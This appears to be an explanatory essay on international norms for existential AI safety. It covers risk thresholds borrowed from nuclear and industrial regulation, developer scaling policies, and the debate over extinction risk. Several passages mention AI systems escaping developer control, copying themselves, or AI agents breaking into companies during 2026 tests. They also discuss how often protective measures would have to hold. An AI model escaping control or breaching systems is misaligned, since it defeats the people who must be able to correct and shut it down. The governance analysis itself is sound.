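# International Norms for Existential Safety in Advanced AI

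## What an existential safety norm is and why public bodies would set it

International norms for existential safety in advanced AI are standards that states share for keeping AI systems from causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. As of early December 2026, no treaty on the subject exists. Governments have long had international norms for other dangerous technologies, chiefly nuclear weapons and nuclear power but also biological and chemical weapons and civil aviation, and most proposals for AI borrow from them. The companies that build the most capable AI systems have written their own safety limits, which they apply to themselves and can change. Much of the case for an international norm depends on whether these limits are enough.

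### Terms

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of an equally irreversible loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that left no survivors would be a clear example. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its standard definition, and *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) compares two versions of it. In 2002 he wrote of an outcome that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2013 he specified its potential for "desirable future development". What counts as a desirable future is much less clear than what counts as extinction, which matters to anyone who wants states to agree on a text.

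*Existential safety* means keeping existential risk from a technology acceptably low. The term entered AI research largely through *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), which surveys 29 research directions that might help humanity survive AI. Keeping a self-driving car on the road in the rain is safety in the ordinary sense, while existential safety includes keeping machine-run industries from pushing the air or temperature past what human bodies can stand. Critch explained the need for a separate term in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. Researchers worried about extinction had been using "AI safety" as a euphemism for their subject, and some of them ended up claiming that preventing self-driving car crashes was not AI safety. Critch reserves "existential"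 for literal extinction, because people argue far less about what extinction is than about what would be equally bad. The wider usage also includes a permanent *loss of control*, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system.

A *norm* is a shared standard of what states or companies must or must not do, whether or not it is legally binding. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and many scholars of international relations partly credit a norm that took hold decades before any treaty banned such use outright. *Soft law* consists of written international commitments that carry no legal obligation. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, for example, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. A *treaty* is a written agreement that binds states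 under international law. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, member states without nuclear weapons gave up the right to acquire them and accepted inspections.

*Public risk control* means that publicly accountable bodies, rather than developers, decide how much risk anyone may impose on everyone else, and enforce that decision. For example, an American utility needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to run a reactor. The utility supplies the safety analysis, but the commission judges whether the analysis is good enough and can order the plant to shut down.

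### The argument for public control

The argument starts from consent, because a developer that trains a dangerous system puts several billion people at risk without asking them. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch gives the example of a 1 percent chance of death in exchange for a doubled lifespan, which some people would gladly accept and others would refuse. No developer can choose correctly for both groups. Developers do not seem to have tried very hard to find out what risks people would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a zero for consulting the public or regulators about acceptable risk, and another zero for justifying its departure from the risk tolerances of other industries. These grades are an example from a single company and do not show how widespread the problem is.

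Lack of consent is not a sufficient argument on its own, since it would also rule out motor traffic and chemical plants. The law lets people impose those risks on strangers largely because the injured can sue afterward and an insurer will pay. Extinction would leave no one to sue and no court to hear the case, and even a catastrophe well short of extinction would exceed anything a developer could pay. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was worth around $1.3 trillion some days after its stock market debut in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The world economy produces well over $100 trillion a year, so selling the entire company would cover about 1 percent of one year's output. The nuclear industry faced the same problem in 1957, when private insurers would cover only about $60 million per reactor.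 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of public indemnity and capped liability at the total. Lawsuits can still deter the smaller failures that might precede a large one, but the largest harms have to be controlled before developers act.

Developers might still set such a norm themselves if caution were profitable. Critch and Krueger quote the researcher Jason Matheny, who in 2007 called extinction risks market failures because whoever invests in reducing them gets no perceptible benefit. Critch expects companies to work hard on making AI robust and obedient to its users, because customers pay for that. But he expects them to neglect problems that are hard, unprofitable and nobody's job, such as getting AI systems from rival companies and countries to work together without collectively causing harm. He compares this to air pollution, where each driver gains a little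 and everyone loses more.

Competition also discourages delay. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that six weeks is a substantial postponement when only a few months often separate the leading American companies, and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. However, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose when it announced the postponement on November 30. This counts against the claim that investors always punish caution, though an immediate market reaction reveals little about whether customers will move to a rival over the following months. A developer still cannot rely on being rewarded for safety, and a rule binding all developers at once would remove most of the competitive disadvantage of delaying.

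The harm would also cross borders. A license issued in one country does not protect people from a system that a company builds in another. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces a joint statement by Chinese and Western AI scientists who met in Venice in 2024. They wrote that governments should treat AI safety as a global public good because the risks are global, and that developers should have to demonstrate safety to their domestic authorities under frameworks that other states recognize. States may find it easier to agree on this than on other questions about AI. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), governments disagree about what counts as bias or misinformation, but there is relatively more international consensus that a loss of control should be avoided.

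Public bodies would not necessarily choose well. Regulators depend on developers for much of what they know. Governments also compete with one another, and a state that expects a military advantage from AI has the same motive to cut corners as a company that expects a commercial one. The argument for public control is that public bodies are more accountable than companies to the people exposed to the risk. At least in some countries, those people can vote out a government or challenge a regulator in court, and they have no comparable power over a chief executive.

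### Limits that developers set for themselves

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy relies on *capability thresholds*, which are limits defined by what an AI system can do and serve as a proxy for limits on risk. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organization GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protective measures in place before its models reached the next capability level. GovAI describes policies of this sort as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

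Anthropic removed the pledge to pause from version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the recommendations. It argues that if one developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

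Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations. The first is when it has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay only for as long as it believes its lead is significant. In that version, "highly capable" meant able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is under control, and Anthropic has yet to match them. Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, the case in which a pause would matter most.

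The decision stays inside Anthropic. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, determine whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a say in choosing directors, must explicitly approve going ahead when the case for it relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same risk anyway. Anthropic requires an outside review when a report covers highly capable models and the public version omits important information. The reviewers publish their opinion but cannot block the company's decision.

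The changelog in the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists four more revisions in under five months. Some strengthened oversight. In April the company clarified that it might also pause in situations that neither promise covers, and it gave the Trust the power to approve outside reviewers. But it also cut the guaranteed readership of fully unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic twice reworked the threshold for automated AI research, and in July it specified that a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools merely keep the overall rate of progress from slowing. The company says the onset of rapid self-improvement has proven hard to define in measurable terms, which is probably true. Still, Anthropic is changing a threshold that its own models are approaching.

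OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra followed the same pattern, but faster. On September 1, 2026, the company classed Astra as "Critical" for cyber capability under its own Preparedness Framework, the first time it had placed a model at that level. On September 3 it began giving selected customers a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and it limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI itself defined the level, judged that Astra had reached it, chose the restrictions and decided that they were adequate, which they may well have been.

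Developers can also do more than they have promised. On November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed training its next one from November to January, although no incident had forced it to, Scripps News reports. It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses newly trained models for research on their successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the risk of disaster depends on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. This is a reason to value voluntary restraint but also to make restraint mandatory, as Amodei himself concludes. Under his proposal, as Mathur summarizes it, regulators could block the training, internal use and commercial release of models whose risks they found unacceptable. Anthropic had already stated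 in its February policy that third-party governance of all frontier developers was probably the best way to implement its recommendations. In their existing agreement with President Trump, the companies, including Anthropic, commit to policing themselves.

### The dispute over the premise

All of this presupposes that AI could destroy humanity or slip permanently out of its control, and some prominent researchers reject the idea.

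Critch and Krueger argue that if humanity goes extinct, human activity is a likelier cause than nature. Natural causes have not driven humanity extinct in the past 100 centuries. Laplace's rule of succession gives an event that has not occurred in *n* trials a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) on the next trial, so the rough ceiling for natural extinction in the coming century is 1/102, or about 1 percent. They define *prepotent* AI as AI whose deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and which no group of people could stop even if they all agreed to. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can run under the ocean or on Mars. An unstoppable transformation could therefore unintentionally destroy a condition that people need to survive. Critch and Krueger attach no probability to this, and their stated aim is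 to help researchers think about the possibility, not to show that it is likely.

In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, which Critch and Krueger cite, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent probability to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from human-level AI, such as human extinction. Such figures are guesses by people with no record of forecasting anything similar. The Venice statement warns that loss of human control or malicious use of AI could be catastrophic for all of humanity. The group behind it includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize.

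Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that talk of AI as an existential threat was "complete B.S." In September 2026 he was still arguing, in the French outlet *Alliancy*, that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, compared fears of an existential threat from AI in 2015 to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2023 he accused large companies of stoking fears of extinction to obtain rules that would burden their open-source competitors.

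LeCun's technical argument weakens forecasts that today's methods will lead directly to *superintelligence*, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. (Since September 2026 the Trump administration has also used "super intelligence" more loosely, for AI in general.) The argument has less force against Critch and Krueger, who deliberately avoid assuming superintelligence. They point out that a virus can kill its host without being cleverer than the host, and that an AI system that copied itself and consumed resources fast enough might not need general intelligence to be deadly either. That scenario is also hypothetical. Ng's comparison was mainly a claim about timing, and it has become less convincing since AI agents broke into real companies during tests in 2026, although a break-in is very far from extinction. His charge of self-interest doesn't rule out the danger,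 since a company can exaggerate a real danger for profit, but it is a good reason not to let developers draft the rules.

States could agree on a norm that treats losing control of advanced AI as unacceptable without first agreeing on how likely it is. The disagreement would return when they discussed what they would give up to avoid it, since a government that puts the risk at one in ten thousand will sacrifice much less than one that puts it at one in ten.

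Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp consider the study of global catastrophes vital but criticize whose values have shaped it. The approach they call techno-utopian combines three beliefs. Transhumanism sees value in moving beyond the present human form; total utilitarianism seeks the largest possible sum of well-being; and strong longtermism holds that effects on the far future can outweigh the interests of people alive now. They argue that under Bostrom's definition, a billion years of sustainable and equitable human life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe alongside nuclear extinction, an equivalence most people would probably find strange. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family to which utilitarianism belongs. In the original version of their paper, *Democratising Risk*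 (2021), they also examine the field's funding. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy, a foundation built on a Facebook co-founder's fortune, had given $196 million in grants for potential risks from AI, not all of them existential.

Cremer and Kemp grant that an unrepresentative view may still be correct. They worry about what happens when a small group defines the danger and then recommends exceptional measures against it, since those measures could themselves do great harm. They want democratic procedures to decide which risks are worth taking, which supports public control of an AI norm. Their critique is also a reason to keep the broad definition out of an agreement. A text confined to extinction and permanent loss of control would not require a government to hold any view about posthuman futures. The Venice statement represents a somewhat wider group, because its signatories come from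 China as well as the West, but eminent scientists are a small elite too.

### What a norm has to settle

If states agreed that nobody may deploy an AI system that people cannot shut down, they would still have to settle most of the details. No engineer can promise that a shutdown will never fail, so the states would need a *risk threshold*, a limit stated as a probability of a given harm over a given time. They would have to say which acts the rule covers, since a system can escape control during training or internal use, before any release. They would also have to decide whether some of those acts are *red lines*, prohibited whatever their benefits. The developer would presumably have to show that a shutdown works through a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Someone else would have to check the developer's claims, possibly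 inside a rival's data centers, which is called *verification*. The states would need to decide whether a country where a shutdown failed must warn the others, and how quickly. The agreement would need a body with the authority to adopt it and to amend it as the technology changed. A government that believed it could gain a decisive lead by ignoring the rule would also need some reason to obey it.

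## How much risk the public may be made to bear

Regulators who license dangerous technologies cannot demand zero risk, so they have to decide how much is acceptable. Many set the limit as a probability of death per year. Nuclear power has some of the most developed limits of this kind, and proposals for AI tend to borrow from them. The resulting limits differ greatly depending on whether they protect one person or guard against many deaths at once.

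### The American nuclear safety goals

In 1954 Congress required the Atomic Energy Commission to ensure "adequate protection" of the public from nuclear reactors, and left the agency to define the term. The agency could not calculate the probability of an accident, so its engineers imagined severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them, and required barriers that would limit the damage. A method for estimating the probability arrived only in 1975, when a government study known as WASH-1400 used *probabilistic risk assessment*. In this method, analysts list the chains of failures that could lead to an accident, estimate how likely each failure is, and combine the estimates into an overall frequency for the accident.

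After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission recommended that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licensed reactors, state its safety objectives more clearly. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history the NRC published in 2025, traces the seven years of argument that led to the final policy of August 1986. Under that policy, for an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

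About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year at the time, so the limit for prompt death, at 0.1 percent of that risk, comes to 5 in 10 million a year. The limit for cancer comes to about 2 in a million. The commission considered 0.1 percent low enough that people living or working near a plant would have no special concern about it, though many in the industry had argued for 1 percent. The figure is a judgment about what people will tolerate, and another commission might have chosen differently.

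Nobody can observe a risk of 5 in 10 million directly, so the NRC also uses limits on events inside the plant. Severe damage to the reactor core should occur less than once in 10,000 years of operation. The commission left this figure out of the 1986 policy but restored it in 1990 as a subsidiary benchmark. The 1986 policy also proposed that a large release of radioactive material should occur less than once in a million years of operation, without defining "large". The staff spent several years trying to define it. In 1993, even with decades of engineering data, they concluded that any definition used with the one-in-a-million figure would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to represent, and the commission let them stop. They proposed to rely instead on the core damage figure and a 1 in 10 limit on the chance that the containment building fails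 once the core is damaged. Multiplied together, these limits allow a release about once in 100,000 years of operation.

The commission uses the goals mainly to judge whether its regulations as a whole are strict enough. It does not use any of these figures to decide whether a particular plant gets its license, because it concluded in 1990 that the calculations were still too uncertain for that. The NRC history contradicts *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a comparison of industries by Behrens and Özcan for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, which states that American operators must demonstrate a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000.

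The 1983 trial version of the policy also left out sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material, because the commission saw no basis for measuring either risk. A limit copied from nuclear power would therefore cover only accidents. States that also wanted to cover misuse of AI by terrorists or hostile governments would have to justify a figure some other way.

### The British limits

Sir Frank Layfield, who conducted the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, wanted the public to have an accurate account of the risks. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) responded in February 1988 with a document that explained how it controlled nuclear risks and compared them with other risks. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended the approach beyond nuclear power, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation still treats it as central to its framework.

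British regulators sort risks into three regions (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*). *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that, for a member of the public near a nuclear plant, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those two figures, the operator may carry on only if the risk is *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), which means adding protective measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

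Suppose a chemical plant exposes each of its 10,000 neighbors to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death per year, or one expected death every 10 years. A filter that halved the risk for 40 years would save about two lives. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, suggested in 1980 that preventing an early death was worth spending $5 million. By that measure the filter is worth $10 million. Under ALARP the operator would probably still have to buy the filter if it cost $15 million, since a cost somewhat above the benefit is not grossly disproportionate, but could refuse if it cost $500 million.

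By the same arithmetic, lowering the annual probability of extinction by one in a million would be worth about $41 billion a year for a world population of 8.2 billion. A government that applied ALARP to AI would therefore demand expensive precautions and long delays even for small reductions in risk. Critics complain that ALARP is vague and discourages innovation. The vagueness would be a serious problem in an international agreement, because two governments could apply the phrase in good faith and set very different requirements.

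### Individual and societal risk

*Individual risk* is the probability that a particular person dies from an activity in a given year. *Societal risk* concerns the probability that a single event kills many people. A plant with 10 neighbors and an identical plant with 10,000 may impose the same individual risk, but an accident at the second could kill a thousand times as many.

The NRC's numerical limits are all on individual risk. Even its cancer objective, which refers to "the population in the area", does not depend on how many people are affected, as the advisory committee pointed out in 1985. For society as a whole, the NRC has only a qualitative goal that nuclear power should be about as safe as competing ways of generating electricity, or safer. In 1980 the advisory committee had proposed a numerical limit based on that comparison. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant kills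 between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, and proposed that nuclear plants cause fewer than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, with a target of fewer than two.

Regulators who put numbers on societal risk often use an *F–N curve*. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, *N*, and the vertical axis shows *F*, how often per year accidents kill at least that many people. Both axes are logarithmic. The regulator draws a line across the chart, and an activity whose accidents plot above the line is intolerable. HSE fixed one point on its line by deciding that an accident that kills 50 or more people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. It based the figure on a study of Canvey Island, on the Thames, so the limit reflects the risk the public had in effect accepted from one cluster of refineries and fuel stores.

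The slope of the line determines how often accidents with other death tolls are permitted. If the permitted frequency falls in inverse proportion to deaths, an accident that kills 500 people is permitted once in 50,000 years. Some experts would make the frequency fall faster, since people seem to fear one accident with 1,000 deaths more than 1,000 accidents with one death each. The NRC's advisory committee proposed raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, which makes an accident with 1,000 deaths count as if it killed about 4,000.

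Regulators agree much more closely on limits for risk to individuals than for risk to groups. Many limit individual risk to 1 in a million a year, largely because they copied the figure from one another. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. British rules for transporting dangerous substances are the most lenient, and Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels are the strictest. The limits differ by a factor of 100,000 even though both countries are rich and European and the technologies are familiar.

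### A limit for human extinction

A limit on individual risk is easy to convert into a limit on extinction risk, because everyone alive faces the same risk. If the NRC's limit for prompt death is applied to AI, the annual probability of extinction may be at most 5 in 10 million. For 8.2 billion people, this implies 8.2 billion × 0.0000005, or about 4,100 expected deaths a year. This figure is a long-run average, in which extinction has a 1 in 2 million chance of happening each year and years without it have no deaths from this risk.

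The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, suggested a limit in 2024 as part of its proposal for a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers would have to show a regulator that their system's risk of loss of control was below, say, 0.002 percent a year, or 2 in 100,000. If loss of control killed everyone, a risk at that limit would mean about 164,000 expected deaths a year.

The HSE limit for industrial accidents gives a far smaller number. That limit is 1 in 5,000 for an accident causing 50 deaths. If it is lowered in inverse proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for 8.2 billion deaths is 164 million times smaller, or about 1.2 in a trillion.

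| Limit | What it originally covers | Annual probability of extinction | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory | Loss of control of an AI system | 2 in 100,000 | 164,000 |
| NRC | Prompt death of one person living near a reactor | 5 in 10 million | 4,100 |
| HSE, extended | Industrial accident with 50 or more deaths | about 1 in a trillion | 0.01 |

The largest figure is about 16 million times the smallest. A factor of roughly 400,000 comes from the difference between limiting individual risk and limiting societal risk. The NRC limit doesn't cap the number of people exposed, so it permits a few ten-thousandths of an expected death a year when 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant, and 4,100 expected deaths a year when all of humanity is exposed. The HSE limit, extended in inverse proportion, holds expected deaths at 0.01 a year, or one per century,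 however many people are exposed.

The remaining factor of 40 is the gap between the Observatory's figure and the NRC's limit for prompt death. The Observatory describes 0.002 percent as the safety threshold that society accepts for nuclear reactors, but it matches none of the limits above. It is a fifth of the NRC's figure for core damage, 20 times its figure for a large release and 10 times its cancer limit. It is also twice the French limit for core damage, which is 1 in 100,000. The closest match is a 2008 estimate by the Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body, that reactors in the United States would suffer core damage about once in 50,000 years of operation. If the figure does come from there, it is a prediction of how reactors perform, not a limit imposed on them. Core damage is also a much milder event than one that endangers everyone. About half the core melted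 at Three Mile Island, and the accident killed no one directly. The Observatory offered its number only as an example, but a government that adopted it would be letting AI endanger everyone about as often as the Institute expected a reactor to suffer core damage.

Extending the HSE limit to extinction also has problems. Published F–N curves usually stop at around 10,000 deaths, so extending one to 8.2 billion takes it nearly a million times beyond its intended range. The result also depends on the figures chosen. The Swiss figures would give a limit thousands of times stricter still, and the advisory committee's exponent of 1.2 would lower the British limit to about 3 in 100 trillion. No test or calculation could show that a technology was that safe. HSE also wrote its limit for a single industrial area, of which Britain has many, while an extinction limit would have to cover a worldwide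 industry.

The NRC's 5 in 10 million is the most useful of the three, as an upper bound. Extinction is one of many ways a person could die because of AI, so the probability of extinction cannot be higher than the individual risk. An annual extinction risk above 5 in 10 million would put every person on Earth above the limit meant for Americans living beside a reactor. Concern about losing everyone at once is a reason to set a lower limit. One way to do this is to apply the NRC's 0.1 percent to the background risk of extinction instead of accidental death. Critch and Krueger put the natural risk of extinction at roughly 1 percent per century at most, or 1 in 10,000 a year, and 0.1 percent of that is 1 in 10 million a year.

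Advocates of faster development could object that these limits ignore the benefits of AI. Koessler and colleagues accept that greater benefits can justify a higher limit. About 60 million people die each year, so an AI system that prevented even 1 percent of those deaths would save 600,000 lives, more than the 164,000 expected deaths implied by the Observatory's figure. If only expected lives count, a 0.002 percent risk might then be worth accepting. But this calculation treats a small chance of everyone dying as equivalent to the same expected number of separate deaths, and it gives no weight to the later generations that extinction would prevent. It also assumes that people could not get the same benefits from a safer system a few years later. Governments are also likely to disagree about these questions, which concern values as much as facts.

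States would also have to say what the limit applies to. If it applied to each developer separately, six developers could together impose six times the permitted risk. One solution is to limit the combined risk, as American regulators did for rocket launches. They once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast), but later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, about the same total. Choosing a time period is also difficult. A 12-month window fits a company's planning cycle, but it would miss harm that takes several years to appear, such as the harm from helping someone develop a biological weapon.

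### Who sets the limit in other industries

Behrens and Özcan compared nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines to see who decides what counts as safe. In all four, a government agency defines the acceptable risk and the company has to prove that it complies, usually before it may sell or operate anything. Inspectors then return periodically. The form of the limit varies. The American aviation regulator wants the probability of a critical system failure to stay below one in a billion per flight-hour. Food regulators set maximum levels of pesticide residue and acceptable daily intakes of chemicals. Regulators of medicines mostly avoid a fixed limit. They judge whether the benefit to patients outweighs the side effects, and revise that judgment as reports come in from patients.

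The method used for medicines is probably the least suitable for existential risk, although it might appeal to governments that expect large benefits from AI. A patient who risks a drug's side effects may also be cured by it, and can refuse to take it. People who gain nothing from an AI system would still be exposed to its risks. Monitoring after release works for a drug because a regulator can withdraw it when the first patients fall ill, whereas an extinction could not be reversed. Aviation and nuclear power are closer comparisons, since passengers and people living near reactors have to trust a system that they cannot inspect. But even there, regulators have learned a great deal from accidents. Behrens and Özcan observe that several industries came under strict rules only after a disaster, as the drug industry did after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects.

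The two authors then examined what AI developers had published by October 2024. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all described in words the levels at which they would add protective measures or stop, but none had stated an acceptable probability of harm. Some other companies had no definite thresholds at all. Behrens and Özcan conclude that AI companies largely govern themselves, while in the other four industries the state decides. Their study surveys practices and does not test whether those practices made the industries safer.

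### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguish between limits on training compute, capability and risk. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is easy to measure in advance but only loosely related to danger. They would use it to decide which models deserve scrutiny. Capability is a better guide to danger, and developers can test for it. Risk is what the public cares about, but it is the hardest to estimate. Two models that give equally good instructions for making a pathogen can pose very different risks if one is available to anybody and the other only to vetted laboratories. A capability threshold treats them alike unless someone also considers who has access.

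Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in stating a risk threshold anyway. A company that has written one down in advance will find it harder to decide afterward that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. If the same limit applies to cyberattacks and biological weapons, the company can also see where more spending on protection would reduce risk the most. Because a risk threshold does not prescribe particular protective measures, it does not become obsolete when better ones appear. They also argue that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set such thresholds, because any limit involves a judgment about how much risk the public should bear.

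They also discuss the difficulty of choosing a baseline. For cyberattacks, which happen without AI too, they think it usually makes sense to limit the additional risk that a model creates. But if a company may count the models its rivals are about to release as part of the baseline, its own model adds little risk, and every company can excuse its recklessness by pointing to the others. This resembles the argument about rivals that Anthropic's current policy allows. For a new risk such as loss of control, there is no background level to subtract, so a limit on the total risk makes more sense.

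#### Can anyone estimate the probability?

The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the probabilities they require for AI. Nuclear reactor analysts have failure rates for thousands of valves and pumps, but there are few comparable data for AI. Researchers also do not fully understand why models behave as they do, and only governments have some of the relevant information, such as what terrorists intend.

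Surveys of experts support the objection. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the median probability of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10 percent or more. If rewording a question can double the estimate, a limit of 5 in 10 million would probably be hard to enforce. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists and superforecasters hardly changed their estimates after months of trying to persuade one another. The specialists ended with a median of 3 percent for extinction caused by AI by 2100. The superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on shorter-term questions, ended with 0.38 percent. Both studies predate the current generation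 of AI systems, so the same people might answer differently now.

But the spread between these estimates matters less when the limit is very low. Averaged over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent comes to about 0.005 percent a year. That is more than twice the Observatory's figure and about 100 times the NRC's limit for prompt death. The specialists' median is eight times the superforecasters'. All of these medians are above every limit in the table, so a regulator who took any of them seriously would conclude that the risk is too high. The regulator would need better estimates to decide how much protection is enough, or to answer a skeptic like LeCun. The surveys also cover AI as a whole over many decades, and they don't measure how much of the risk comes from a particular model that a company wants to release next month.

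*The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* reports that British regulators intended their three regions to apply even to risks that no one can quantify. An inspector does not need to know the probability of disaster to ask whether a company has omitted an obvious and affordable precaution. This helps with the middle region, where the question is what else the company could reasonably do, but it does not show whether an activity belongs in the unacceptable region, which is the more important question for extinction.

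#### Using a risk threshold to choose a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues accept that today's risk estimates are too unreliable to be the sole basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. They recommend using a risk threshold to help choose the capability thresholds that companies apply from day to day. The regulator or company first states how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then build a *risk model*, which sets out the steps leading from a capability to a harm, and use it to find the capability threshold, the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the acceptable limit unless the developer added protective measures.

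A hypothetical example shows how this could work for loss of control. Suppose the limit is an extinction risk of 1 in a million a year. Extinction would require an AI system to escape its developer's control, people to fail to regain control, and the consequences to kill everyone. Nobody can estimate the last two steps with any precision, so a cautious analyst might give each a probability of 1 in 10. The probability of an escape then has to stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. While tests show that a system lacks the skills to escape, the developer can rely on that. Once the system has those skills, the developer needs protective measures that hold 9,999 times out of 10,000, even if there is only one attempt a year. To show that with 95 percent confidence, testers would need about 30,000 independent attempts without an escape. They would also have to assume that the system behaves in tests as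 it does in use.

The resulting threshold is only as reliable as the guesses behind it. If the analyst had chosen 1 in 100 for each of the last two steps, the permitted probability of escape would have been 100 times higher. The NRC's staff had far better data when they tried to define a large release, and their figure was still wrong by orders of magnitude. But a company that sets a capability threshold without a risk model is making the same guesses without writing them down. Writing them down lets a regulator or a rival expert challenge the 1 in 10.

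Companies would have a motive to choose favorable estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors, and that different people estimate different steps toward harm. One expert might judge how much a model helps a terrorist acquire a pathogen, while another judges how much it helps with the release. An assessor who sees only one step finds it harder to steer the final result. Dividing the work does little to prevent errors that all the assessors share, such as overlooking a way of causing harm.

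#### Developments since 2024

When Koessler and colleagues published their paper in June 2024, companies were writing thresholds for capabilities that their models did not yet have. Models have since begun to cross those thresholds, as GPT-6 Astra did in September 2026. The break-ins by AI agents during tests that year provide some of the data on near misses that Koessler and colleagues hoped for. The break-ins offer evidence on how often protective measures fail, but very little on whether people could recover from a much larger failure.

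Governments have mostly relied on capability thresholds. A US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks signatories to define risk tiers by what a model can do. They may add estimates of probability but do not have to. California's SB 53, signed two months later, defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size, which must exceed 50 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. HSE's societal limit starts from almost the same number of deaths but also limits how often such an accident may happen. The California law requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material" and leaves large developers to set their own thresholds. By early December 2026 no government appeared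 to have set a maximum probability for a catastrophe caused by AI.

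## Bans on particular outcomes, capabilities and activities

States can agree to a ban without agreeing on an acceptable probability of harm. In 1972 they prohibited biological weapons without deciding how many deaths a year would be tolerable. But they do have to agree on what to ban. For AI, this could be an outcome, such as loss of control; a capability, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself without permission; or an activity, such as training a model with more than a set amount of compute. The choice largely determines who would notice a violation and whether they would do so in time to stop it.

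### What a ban can name

A ban on letting an AI system permanently escape human control would directly prohibit the outcome people want to avoid, and it would stay relevant however the technology changed. But enforcers would usually learn of a violation too late. The developer would probably notice first, from its own logs, unless the system had altered them. Everyone else would find out only when the developer told them or damage appeared.

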